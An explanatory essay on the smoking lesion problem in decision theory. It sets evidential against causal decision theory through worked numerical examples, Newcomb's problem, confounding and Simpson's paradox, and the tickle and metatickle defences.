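# "If You're So Smart, Why Are You Dying?": The Smoking Lesion, Evidential Decision Theory and the Lesion Defence

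## What are the objection and the reply, and who makes them?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. In it, smoking does no harm, but smokers get cancer more often than other people because a lesion, a bodily abnormality, tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Philosophers use the case to test evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore whatever the act merely indicates.

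In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Radford Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, adds a short exchange to the case. A healthy non-smoker raises the dying objection by asking a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker replies with the lesion defence, "Because I have the lesion, through no fault of my own", which Neal finds convincing. Neal also gives the smoker a retort, "You could have done better", since the non-smoker gave up a pleasure and got nothing for it. Neal considers all of this uncontroversial.

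Neal uses the exchange to defend CDT. The dying objection is a deliberate copy of an older taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which followers of EDT aim at followers of CDT. To see what the copy proves, if anything, the reader needs an exact statement of each theory and the problem that the older taunt comes from.

### Two ways to value an act

Under both theories a rational person maximises expected utility. You list the ways the world might be, multiply the value of each outcome by a probability, and add up the products. The quarrel is over which probability to use. EDT uses the probability of each state given that you perform the act:

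V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states of the world, and u is how much you value the outcome. The letter V goes back to Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, who used it for the value of an act as news. They wrote U for an act's power to bring about what you want. Several formulas for U now exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats them as equivalent in ordinary cases. The philosopher David Lewis's is the easiest to apply to a lesion:

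U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. The probability of K is not conditional on A, so you judge how likely each hypothesis is from what you already know, without counting the act you are considering as evidence.

EDT and CDT usually recommend the same act. Suppose a student reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so she needn't study. She overlooks the fact that studying affects whether she passes. EDT avoids this mistake because passing is more probable given that she studies, and CDT avoids it because studying helps cause her to pass. The theories can disagree only when an act is a sign of something it doesn't help cause. Coin tosses give a simple example of such a sign. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should expect heads a little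 more on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

EDT is attractive partly because it doesn't mention causes. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that this would be convenient in a theory of rational choice, since probabilistic dependence is well understood and causation is not.

### Newcomb's problem and the older taunt

The standard case in which the theories conflict is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already examined you, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. You know all of this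 when you choose.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal works out the EDT values for a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Taking one box comes to 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both comes to 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. So EDT favours one box, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05 percent. The accuracy is irrelevant for CDT, because your choice can't change whether the million is already in the box, and in each column of the table you get $1,000 more by taking both.

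When the predictor is good, nearly everyone who leaves with a million took one box. This is the source of the taunt, which Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, wrote down in 1981 from the receiving end: "They have their millions and we have our thousands". There is a serious argument inside it. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, in a 2012 paper that Neal quotes, observe that one-boxing has the better average return. Anyone can work this out before choosing. A person who takes both boxes therefore knowingly picks the option that does worse on average, and a theory that recommends doing so looks mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the main rationale for one-boxing. (Two-boxers answer that nobody ever gave them a chance at the million.)

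Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are split, and more than fifty years of debate have not settled it. Critics of EDT therefore wanted a case with the same structure and a less disputed answer.

### Susan, the gene and the lesion

Neal takes the smoking lesion problem from Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. The lesion "screens off" smoking from cancer, meaning that once you know whether a person has the lesion, learning that they smoke gives you no further evidence about their risk of cancer. Susan would rather smoke than abstain, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Ahmed thinks it is clear that she should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees.

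For the theories to conflict, Susan must also care much more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. Learning that she smokes is then bad news on balance, because it raises the probability that she has the lesion, so on a simple application of EDT she should abstain. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's chapter, reports that almost everyone thinks this advice is wrong.

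The example of Susan predates Ahmed's book. Egan had already presented it in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* as typical of the examples on which the case against EDT rests. Medical cases like this are older still, and Neal traces them to Nozick's 1969 paper. Nozick imagined a person deciding whether to go to graduate school who may have inherited a gene that causes both a terrible disease in middle age and a liking for academic life. Going would be evidence of having the gene, but staying away would not remove it.

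The smoking version descends from a similar hypothesis that R. A. Fisher, one of the most distinguished statisticians of the twentieth century, proposed in earnest. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher 1959) collects his letters to medical and scientific journals from 1957 and 1958. Fisher held that nobody had ruled out at least two explanations for the association between cigarettes and lung cancer. An early stage of the cancer might lead people to smoke, or a person's genes might influence both the smoking and the cancer. In support of the second, he cited German data on male twins, in which smoking habits differed distinctly in 24 percent of the identical pairs and about half of the fraternal pairs.

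The twin data are some evidence that genes affect smoking, but not that the same genes cause lung cancer, which Fisher's hypothesis also required. In a 1991 epidemiological article, quoted in the blog post *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), P. D. Stolley complains that Fisher never gathered data or set up a study to pursue the idea. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers kept Fisher's hypothesis as a supposition. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a doctoral dissertation, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's problem among the well-known counterexamples to evidential theories.

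### The conflict in numbers

Some invented figures make the disagreement exact. Half of all people are carriers, meaning that they have the lesion. Cancer strikes 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of everyone else. Of carriers, 80 percent smoke; of the others, 20 percent do. Smoking is worth 1 unit to Susan and escaping cancer is worth 100. In a population of 1,000 this gives:

| | Smoke, get cancer | Smoke, escape it | Abstain, get cancer | Abstain, escape it |
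|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 carriers | 360 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| 500 others | 10 | 90 | 40 | 360 |
| Everyone | 370 | 130 | 130 | 370 |

The first row shows the screening off. Of the 400 carriers who smoke, 360 get cancer, as do 90 of the 100 who abstain, so the rate is 90 percent either way. In the second row, it is 10 percent either way. Smoking looks dangerous only in the bottom row, which combines the two groups.

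EDT works from the bottom row. Susan knows of nothing that sets her apart from the other 999, so she asks how people fare who do what she is thinking of doing. Of the 500 smokers, 400 are carriers, so the probability that she is a carrier, given that she smokes, is 0.8. Her probability of escaping cancer, given that she smokes, is then

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

and the value of smoking is 0.26 × 100 + 1 = 27. Given that she abstains, the probability that she is a carrier falls to 0.2, her probability of escaping is

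0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

and the value of abstaining is 74. On this reckoning she should abstain, and it isn't close.

CDT works from the first two rows and holds the lesion fixed. If Susan is a carrier, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.1 whatever she does, so smoking is worth 11 and abstaining 10. If she is not a carrier, the figures are 91 and 90. She has no idea which she is, beyond the fact that half of all people are carriers, so she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5:

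U(smoke) = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 91 = 51

U(abstain) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50

Smoking scores exactly 1 unit higher than not smoking, which is the value of smoking itself. The difference would be the same if she were almost certain that she was a carrier, or almost certain that she wasn't.

The four numbers can be thought of as averages that a researcher could measure. A survey of people who chose for themselves would give 27 and 74. An experiment that assigned people to smoke or abstain by coin toss would give 51 and 50. Carriers would then be equally common in both groups, and half of each group would get cancer.

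EDT's recommendation does not depend much on the particular figures. If 51 percent of carriers and 49 percent of non-carriers smoked, a weak correlation, EDT would still favour abstaining, by 50.8 to 50.2. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents a similar model in which cancer is ten times as bad as smoking is good. EDT favours abstaining there too, with −2 for abstaining and −7 for smoking.

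### Who speaks for which theory

In Neal's exchange, the non-smoker has acted as naive EDT recommends, and the smoker has acted as CDT recommends. "Naive" is Neal's word for applying EDT with the bare statistics, as in the sums above, and leaving out anything Susan might know about herself. The non-smoker corresponds to the one-boxer in the older taunt, and the smoker to the two-boxer. Good health corresponds to the million, and the pleasure of smoking to the thousand. The lesion settled who would have good health before anyone chose, just as the prediction settled whether the million would be there.

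The dying objection is a point in favour of EDT, though this is easy to get backwards. Taken alone, it is what a confident abstainer ought to say, given the 370 healthy abstainers and 370 smokers with cancer. The exchange damages EDT only if the smoker has a good answer.

If the answer is good, it damages EDT in two ways. The plainer one is that EDT seems to require a pointless sacrifice from Susan. She gives up 1 unit, but this doesn't remove her lesion, if she has one, or change her risk of cancer. It improves only her evidence. In another 1981 paper, Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". The smoker's retort, "You could have done better", is the same complaint, made directly to the abstainer. It applies to every abstainer in the table, including the sick ones, because each would have had the same health and one more pleasure if they had smoked.

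Tobacco history shows how odd the advice is. When cigarette companies promoted the idea that smoking and cancer share a genetic cause, they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes, a believer who followed EDT in this simple way would have quit, whether smoking caused the cancer or only indicated it.

The other form of damage is to the best-known argument for EDT, which appeals to the higher average winnings of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. The same argument can be made about smoking. Abstainers do better on average than smokers, by 74 to 27, and anyone can work this out before choosing. A person who smokes therefore knowingly picks the option that does worse on average, so a theory that recommends smoking looks mistaken. The premises are true in the example and the reasoning is the same as in the argument against two-boxing,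 yet hardly anybody accepts the conclusion. The lesion defence seems to explain why. The smokers did worse because most of them were already carriers before they lit a cigarette. If that explanation is right, a difference in average returns does not by itself show which choice was rational. One-boxers who appeal to their average winnings then need to explain why averages should count with boxes and not with cigarettes, which they may be able to do. Even if this argument for EDT fails, the theory itself may still be right.

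Both charges assume that EDT tells Susan to abstain, which many of its defenders deny. They say that she already gets the bad news from feeling a desire to smoke, so the act adds none (the "tickle defence"). Whether they can say so depends on how the lesion causes smoking. Ahmed writes that it "tends to cause" smoking but doesn't specify how. It might give its carriers a craving, which is the desire version of the problem and the one most people picture. It might instead change how carriers reason about what to do, making them more likely to follow a rule like CDT. In this reasoning version, the smoker who says "through no fault of my own" is blaming the lesion for the same reasoning that the abstainer has questioned.

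## Does the reply succeed when the lesion works through desire?

In the desire version of the problem, the lesion makes its carriers like cigarettes, and they smoke because they want to. The abstainer asked whether the smoker had chosen well. It is easy to sympathise with a sick smoker who replies "Because I have the lesion, through no fault of my own", since nobody chooses to have a lesion, but that sympathy doesn't show whether smoking was a good choice.

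The smoker's answer conflates an excuse with a causal explanation. The excuse is that the smoker isn't to blame for having the lesion. The explanation, which is the only part that defends the decision to smoke, is that the lesion affected the smoker's health and the decision didn't.

### Blame and cause

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) uses a version of the problem in which smoking, as well as the lesion, may cause cancer. In the extreme case, the lesion causes only a craving, and only smoking raises the risk of cancer. Suppose 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of abstainers get cancer, whether or not they have the lesion. If smoking is still worth 1 unit and escaping cancer 100, the expected value for everyone is 0.1 × 100 + 1 = 11 from smoking and 0.9 × 100 = 90 from abstaining.

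In this case too, a smoker with cancer might have the lesion through no fault of her own. We might forgive her for smoking, since cravings are hard to resist. But she gave up 79 units for a cigarette habit, and the answer to "why are you dying?" is probably that she smoked. Her excuse is as good as it was before, even though her decision was terrible.

Conversely, Susan can be at fault for her lesion and still be right to smoke. Suppose smoking is harmless again, but she got the lesion by handling a chemical without the gloves she had been told to wear. Smoking still adds 1 unit and takes nothing away.

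The words "through no fault of my own" are still useful, because they suggest that the decision played no part in producing the lesion, which the defence requires. If smoking caused the lesion and the lesion caused the cancer, "because I have the lesion" would be true but would be no defence, since the smoker would have brought on the lesion by smoking. The defence therefore depends on the direction of causation, not on whether anyone is innocent.

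The lesion defence can also fail when the lesion is the *main* cause of the difference between smokers and abstainers. In the original figures, 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of others get cancer. If smoking adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, it is worth 6 to a carrier, against 10 for abstaining, and 86 to anyone else, against 90. Smokers then average 22 and abstainers 74. The lesion accounts for 48 of the 52 units between them, so a sick smoker could truthfully say that smokers are sicker mostly because of the lesion. She would still have chosen badly, by 4 units. Even one extra percentage point of risk would cancel the pleasure of smoking. The defence works in the standard story only because smoking adds no risk there.

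### Comparing carriers with carriers

With the added risk back at zero, the picture changes once you sort people by whether they have the lesion:

| | Smokers' average | Abstainers' average | Smokers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| Others | 91 | 90 | +1 |
| Everyone | 27 | 74 | −47 |

Smokers do better than abstainers among both carriers and non-carriers, but much worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because 80 percent of smokers are carriers, compared with only 20 percent of abstainers. Carriers do 80 units worse on average, since their chance of escaping cancer is 0.1 rather than 0.9. The difference in carrier rates therefore puts abstainers ahead by (0.8 − 0.2) × 80 = 48 units. Smokers gain 1 unit from enjoying their cigarettes, which reduces the gap to 47.

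None of the 47 units is a benefit of abstaining. In a sample of abstainers where 80 percent are carriers, as among the smokers, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26, 1 less than the smokers get.

This is a standard example of what statisticians call confounding, as Sjölander points out. A third factor affects both the act and the outcome, so the people who perform the act differ from the people who don't before they do anything. He writes the difference between actual smokers and actual abstainers as

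E(U | A = 1) − E(U | A = 0)

where U is utility and A is 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. The effect of smoking is a different quantity,

E(U(1)) − E(U(0))

which compares a world where everyone smokes with a world where nobody does. The abstainer who raises the dying objection is quoting the first quantity, −47, as if it were the second, which is +1.

Ian Wells makes a similar diagnosis of the older taunt, "Why ain'cha rich?" In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, he argues that it is best read as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are rich, supposedly because they choose more rationally. To test the inference, he invents Bluecomb, a problem with the same two boxes in which the million goes to people whom a reliable observer has judged to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes,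 takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is far richer because of eye colour, and loses $1,000 a month by taking only one box.

The lesion resembles the eye colour. In both cases, a physical trait largely determined who would have the big prize, and the people who have it also happen to leave the small one behind. So the absence of the lesion explains abstainers' good health better than their good sense does.

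Wells thinks we can sometimes learn about decisions from their results. In his Coin Toss problem, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and you may buy the box for $3,000 or take it for nothing. Dudley always buys it and loses $2,000 a month on average, while Watson takes it for nothing and gains $1,000. Here the results show that Dudley is choosing badly, because the coin gives both men the same opportunities. An experiment that assigned people to smoke or abstain by coin toss would be fair in the same way, and the smokers would do better, as we have seen, by 51 to 50.

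Two-boxers give a form of this reply when they argue that people who left with $1,000 never had an opportunity to make more. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" and argues that it fails for at least one version of Newcomb's problem if we accept a common view about when outside control takes away a person's opportunities. His argument requires somebody who monitors the chooser's brain and stands ready to rig the payout. Nobody does anything like that in the smoking lesion problem, so the argument doesn't affect the sick smoker's reply.

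### Who faces the same choice?

A better objection for an evidentialist (a follower of EDT) is that the table sorts people by whether they are carriers, and Susan can't tell whether she is one. It isn't obvious that she should care about the averages within each group.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, supports the causalist side with an imagined dinner for decision theorists. Those with a record of endorsing CDT may order from a five-star menu, and those with a record of endorsing EDT may choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The followers of CDT eat better, but this obviously isn't evidence for their theory. Schwarz concludes that the success of people who follow different rules is relevant only if they all face the same choice, which for him means holding fixed every relevant fact outside their control. By this standard, carriers of the lesion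 choose between 11 and 10, and everybody else chooses between 91 and 90. A sick smoker and a healthy abstainer therefore usually faced different choices, like guests with different menus.

But the guests can read their menus. Wells also assumes that people in Bluecomb know the colour of their own eyes, and he notes that EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes there. An evidentialist can agree about the dinner and Bluecomb but deny that either case is relevant to Susan, whose only evidence is the overall figures. People who know what she knows do far better on average if they abstain, and Ahmed and Price base the case for EDT on this kind of comparison.

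Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019) presents the disagreement as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. In an earlier round of their game show, each contestant saw two transparent cups. Erica's left cup was empty, but a contestant named Fred found $100 in his, took it, and left $10 in the other cup. He ended up richer than Erica, but she says this proves nothing because he faced a different choice. She thinks two people face the same choice if they have the same options, evidence and values. She and Fred had different evidence, since they could see what was in the cups. The 1,000 people in our smoking example do meet her standard, so Erica could consider it fair to compare 27 with 74.

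Chloe suggests another test, which a person passes if the other act would not have done better in the circumstances they should expect given their choice. A smoker should expect to be a carrier with probability 0.8. Smoking is then worth 27 and abstaining would have been worth 26, so the smoker passes. An abstainer should expect to be a carrier with probability 0.2. Abstaining is then worth 74 and smoking would have been worth 75, so the abstainer fails. Chloe later gives up this formula because of trouble in other decision problems, but she keeps the underlying idea that we should judge people by the wealth their choices create, not the wealth they end up with.

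A natural reply to the point about Susan's ignorance is that she doesn't need to know whether she is a carrier, since smoking is better by 1 unit whether or not she is. Not knowing something usually matters because the best act depends on it. For example, if you don't know whether it will rain, you don't know whether to carry an umbrella.

Susan's simple reason to smoke is that smoking is better for her whether or not she is a carrier. A student who skips her studying has the same kind of reason. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives numbers for her case. If she is going to pass, not studying is worth 5 to her and studying is worth 1. If she is going to fail, the values are −2 and −8. Not studying is better either way. But studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, so the expected value of studying is 0.1, and that of not studying is −0.6. An act that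 is better in every state is therefore the right one only if the states are independent of the act. For this independence, CDT requires that the act not affect the state, while EDT requires that it not be evidence about the state. Susan's smoking doesn't affect whether she is a carrier, but in our example it is evidence that she is, so an evidentialist can consistently reject her reason.

Schwarz admits that he can't justify his way of grouping people without assuming what he wants to prove, and he thinks that Ahmed, who groups people by the information they have, can't either. So the lesion defence won't convert an evidentialist who is willing to say that Susan should abstain. But most evidentialists aren't willing to say so, and the defence is more persuasive to them. The student has an obvious reason to study because studying will help her pass, whereas abstaining won't help Susan with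 anything. Anyone who agrees that Susan should smoke has to explain why the comparison of 27 with 74 doesn't count against smoking. One explanation, which anyone can follow, is that the share of carriers differs between smokers and abstainers.

### "You could have done better"

A smoker who retorts "You could have done better" is accusing the abstainer of a mistake, as well as defending the choice to smoke. The retort relies on a principle that Schwarz calls "Could-Have-Done-Better": you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off.

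The retort assumes that the non-smoker would have enjoyed smoking. We assumed this too when we made smoking worth 1 unit to everyone in our figures, but the assumption is odd in the desire version. If the lesion leads to smoking by making people want to smoke, then people without the lesion should tend to have less desire to smoke. A commenter in the online discussion *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis* goes further, supposing that most people without the lesion find smoking disgusting while most carriers find it pleasant.

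We can build this into the example without changing how many people smoke or get cancer. Suppose all 500 carriers would enjoy smoking, but only 125 of the 500 others would. In both groups, 80 percent of the people who would enjoy smoking smoke, and nobody else does.

| | Smoke | Abstain, but would have enjoyed it | Abstain, and would not have enjoyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 400 | 100 | 0 |
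| Others | 100 | 25 | 375 |
| Average value | 27 | 26 | 90 |

The retort is true of the 125 people in the middle column and false of the 375 on the right, who gave up nothing. It is even less likely to be true of the person in Neal's exchange, who is healthy, because only about 33 of the 370 healthy abstainers, or roughly one in eleven, would have enjoyed smoking. A smoker who says "You could have done better" to a healthy abstainer, knowing nothing else about them, will usually be wrong.

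Where the retort does apply, it is exactly right. The people who wanted to smoke and refrained average 26, and the smokers average 27. Cancer strikes 74 percent of both. The refrainers were no healthier for their restraint, and they missed the cigarettes. (The tickle defence starts from the same fact, that among people who share the desire, abstaining is no longer good news.)

The right-hand column also somewhat weakens the dying objection. The abstainers' average of 74, which looked like the reward for following EDT, comes mostly from people who don't like cigarettes and would abstain under CDT as well. They are healthy because they tend not to have the lesion, and they abstain because they have no reason to smoke, so neither fact counts in favour of EDT. The middle column shows how people fare when they give up a pleasure because it would be bad news, and they do slightly worse than the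 smokers.

The retort therefore has to take account of what each person likes. Suppose that smoking is unpleasant enough to cost the 375 uninterested people 2 units each. Making everyone smoke would then lower the average by 0.125 units, although 625 of the 1,000 people would still gain. Sjölander ranks decision theories by what would happen if a policy-maker imposed each one on a whole population, and he defines CDT in terms of averages like this. On that definition of CDT, everyone should now abstain, including Susan, who likes smoking. His remedy is "personal decision theory", in which each person considers what the act would do for them in particular. He also suspects that some writers already understand CDT in roughly this way. Lewis's formula, as we have used it, already uses the chooser's own values, so under it Susan should smoke and somebody who hates cigarettes should not.

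A smoker can give up the retort and still use the lesion defence. An abstainer who dislikes cigarettes made no mistake, but neither did the smoker, because each did what was best for them. The lesion still explains why the smoker is more likely to be ill.

### How far the agreement goes

Almost everyone agrees that Susan should smoke, though a few people in online debates say they would abstain, especially if the correlation were perfect. Those who agree include people who otherwise disagree about decision theory. Ahmed thinks she should smoke, although he is a leading defender of EDT. So do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reject both EDT and CDT and would take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out their own theory, treats the smoking lesion problem as independent evidence that EDT is irrational.

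People who agree about what Susan should do may disagree about why. Neal thinks that the causal story persuades them. Everyone knows that physical abnormalities can make people ill, and everyone has had desires with physical causes, such as thirst after time in the hot sun. So people can easily picture a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and see that refusing a cigarette would not remove the lesion. If Neal is right, the general agreement also supports the lesion defence, because people already reason as the smoker does.

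Ahmed can't take this route, since he doesn't accept that causal facts unknown to Susan determine which people she should compare herself with. He needs a reason for her to smoke that uses only her own evidence. In the desire version, her evidence includes more than the survey figures, because she can tell that she wants a cigarette.

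## Would a follower of evidential decision theory smoke anyway?

A follower of EDT who craves cigarettes can argue that her theory recommends smoking. This is the tickle defence, named after an imaginary tickle. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) imagines that you feel a tickle in your left little finger if the opaque box in Newcomb's problem contains the million, and feel nothing if it is empty. Once you know whether you have the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money. Similarly, once Susan knows that she has the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, though a craving is a less reliable sign than the tickle.

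Applied to Susan, the argument has five steps:

1. The lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving for cigarettes.
2. Susan can tell that she has the craving.
3. Among people with the craving, carriers are no more likely to smoke than non-carriers.
4. So once Susan has noticed her craving, smoking would not make it any more likely that she has the lesion, or that she will get cancer.
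5. Smoking is therefore no worse news about her health than abstaining, and she would enjoy it, so EDT recommends smoking.

### Adding the craving to the sum

Suppose that 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of other people have the craving. In a population of 1,000, that makes 400 carriers and 100 others, so Susan is a carrier with probability 0.8. Suppose too that nine in ten people with the craving smoke, whether or not they are carriers, and that nobody else does. (A few people with the craving have to abstain, or there would be nobody to show how Susan would fare if she did.)

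| People with the craving | Carriers | Others | Get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 360 | 90 | 333 of 450 (74%) |
| Abstain | 40 | 10 | 37 of 50 (74%) |

Susan's probability of cancer is 0.74 whatever she does, so the EDT values, given the craving, are

V(smoke) = 0.26 × 100 + 1 = 27

V(abstain) = 0.26 × 100 = 26

If Susan ignored her craving, the value of smoking in the same population would be 27 and the value of abstaining about 70. Taking the craving into account doesn't change the value of smoking, because everyone who smokes has it, but it lowers the value of abstaining, because Susan knows she isn't one of the many abstainers who never wanted a cigarette.

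Susan got the bad news when she noticed the craving, which lowered her chance of escaping cancer from 0.5 to 0.26. Refusing the cigarette won't raise it again. Neal writes that a person who recognises the tickle is no longer uncertain about the lesion, but Susan still has a one in five chance of being free of it. The defence requires only that smoking wouldn't change that chance.

### Eells's general argument

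The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this idea into a general defence of EDT in a 1981 paper and a 1982 book, *Rational Decision and Causality*. He believes that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Most philosophers who agree give up EDT, but Eells argues that EDT gives the same advice as CDT there and everywhere else. On his view, as *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) describes it, CDT is superfluous.

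Eells replaces the craving with a "metatickle", a proposition that describes all of a person's beliefs and desires. He assumes that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act the best one for her. He also assumes that she believes this, which is essential because EDT uses her own probabilities. If Susan suspected that the lesion could make her smoke in some other way, the defence might fail for her even if she was wrong.

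Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the argument out in symbols. Let C be the lesion, A smoking, S cancer and T the metatickle. Eells's assumption is that

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

so people with the same beliefs and desires are equally likely to smoke, with or without the lesion. Someone who knows her own beliefs and desires gives T a probability of 1, which means that she can leave it out:

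P(A | C) = P(A | not C)

If the lesion makes no difference to the probability of smoking, then smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion:

P(C | A) = P(C | not A)

Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion, so

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

EDT weights outcomes by the probability on the left of this last line, and CDT in effect uses the one on the right. Since the two probabilities are equal, the theories rank the acts the same way.

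The last step requires the lesion to screen off smoking from cancer. That is part of Susan's story, but it needn't hold for every common cause. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, therefore defend EDT without this requirement, using assumptions about rational deliberation instead of causality.

Ahmed makes more limited use of the defence. In a chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he looks for real-life decisions in which EDT gives obviously bad advice, and he thinks the defence answers the medical examples. But *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that he accepts that EDT and CDT conflict in some versions of the prisoners' dilemma, in which two similar people must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. So he doesn't share Eells's hope that the theories always agree.

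### How well does Susan have to know herself?

Even if Susan knows that she wants a cigarette, smoking may still be evidence that she has the lesion. Cravings vary in strength, and she may be unable to tell exactly how strong hers is. If carriers tend to have slightly stronger cravings, smoking is evidence of a stronger craving and so of the lesion.

In our example, very little of this is enough to reverse EDT's advice. Carriers are 80 units worse off than other people on average, and smoking is worth 1 unit, so EDT permits smoking only if it would raise Susan's probability of being a carrier by no more than 1/80, or 1.25 percentage points. Suppose that among people with the craving, 90 percent of carriers smoke and 89 percent of the others do. Among people with the craving, carriers then make up 80.2 percent of smokers and 78.4 percent of abstainers. EDT now favours abstaining, which has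 an expected value of 27.3 units, against 26.9 for smoking. Susan could fix this by learning the exact strength of her craving and comparing herself only with people whose craving is equally strong. EDT would also permit smoking with a rise of up to 12.5 points if escaping cancer were worth 10 units instead of 100.

A more basic doubt is whether a rational person has to know her desires. Ahmed, citing the philosopher Paul Horwich, suggests that nobody could apply a decision rule without knowing them. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* replies that decision theory requires only that people choose the best act by the beliefs and desires they actually have. Someone could do this reliably without being able to say what they are, much as people speak grammatically without knowing the rules. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Eells, whose argument is about every rational person. It matters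 less for Susan, since most people can tell when they are craving a cigarette.

Ahmed also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining because smoking would be bad news, and Susan knows that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. If she abstains, all she learns is that she acts to avoid bad news. That may show that she is inclined to follow EDT, but it isn't evidence about her lesion. Abstaining therefore isn't good news, which contradicts the assumption that smoking was worse news.

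*Realistic Newcomb Problems* answers with a variant of the story in which carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and escape it, so they all smoke. Susan doesn't have the lesion and likes cigarettes only slightly, but she knows neither of these things. If she abstains, she can be confident that she isn't a carrier, so EDT recommends abstaining. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply here because Susan no longer knows that smoking would be worse news for her. If she were a carrier, she would prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it. The variant may be coherent, but it is strange because Susan has to be unable to tell a slight liking from a desire so strong that she would accept cancer to satisfy it.

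### Can she find out by deliberating?

Someone who can't observe her desires directly might discover them while making up her mind. Eells wrote in 1985, in a passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, that EDT gives correct advice to a person who "monitors" her own deliberation in the right way. Ahmed similarly suggests that when Susan decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and that she could learn about her desire from this confidence.

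*Realistic Newcomb Problems* argues that the information comes too late. If Susan is already certain that she will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but she has also finished deciding. EDT can't then assign a value to abstaining, because it would have to use probabilities conditional on something she is certain won't happen. If she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news.

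Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed that people judge their options by the beliefs they will have at the end of deliberation. For Susan, this is equivalent to Chloe's test, which only smokers pass. If she were sure she would abstain, smoking would look slightly better, so she couldn't stand by that decision, but she could stand by a decision to smoke.

Susan's deliberation might never reach that decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual change in how likely you think you are to choose each act. Huttegger describes the model for Newcomb's problem, but it works in the same way for smoking. At every moment Susan leans further towards whichever act has the higher EDT value, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion weakens as she becomes surer of either act. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong and abstaining looks much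 better, so she leans towards abstaining. She continues until smoking would raise her probability of being a carrier by only 1.25 percentage points, when the two acts are tied. If she became any surer that she would abstain, smoking would look better and she would lean back. So she gets stuck, almost certain to abstain but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". In this model she ends up smoking only if she was close to certain at the start that she would.

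Eells replied by adding an urge to reach a decision, which keeps people from getting stuck as time runs out. Huttegger objects that this urge is not part of a person's beliefs or preferences, so Eells has in effect invented a new theory. Huttegger instead lets the correlation fade permanently as Susan learns about her inclinations, whichever way she is leaning. She may lean towards abstaining at first, but once the correlation is weak enough, she starts to lean towards smoking and ends up certain to smoke.

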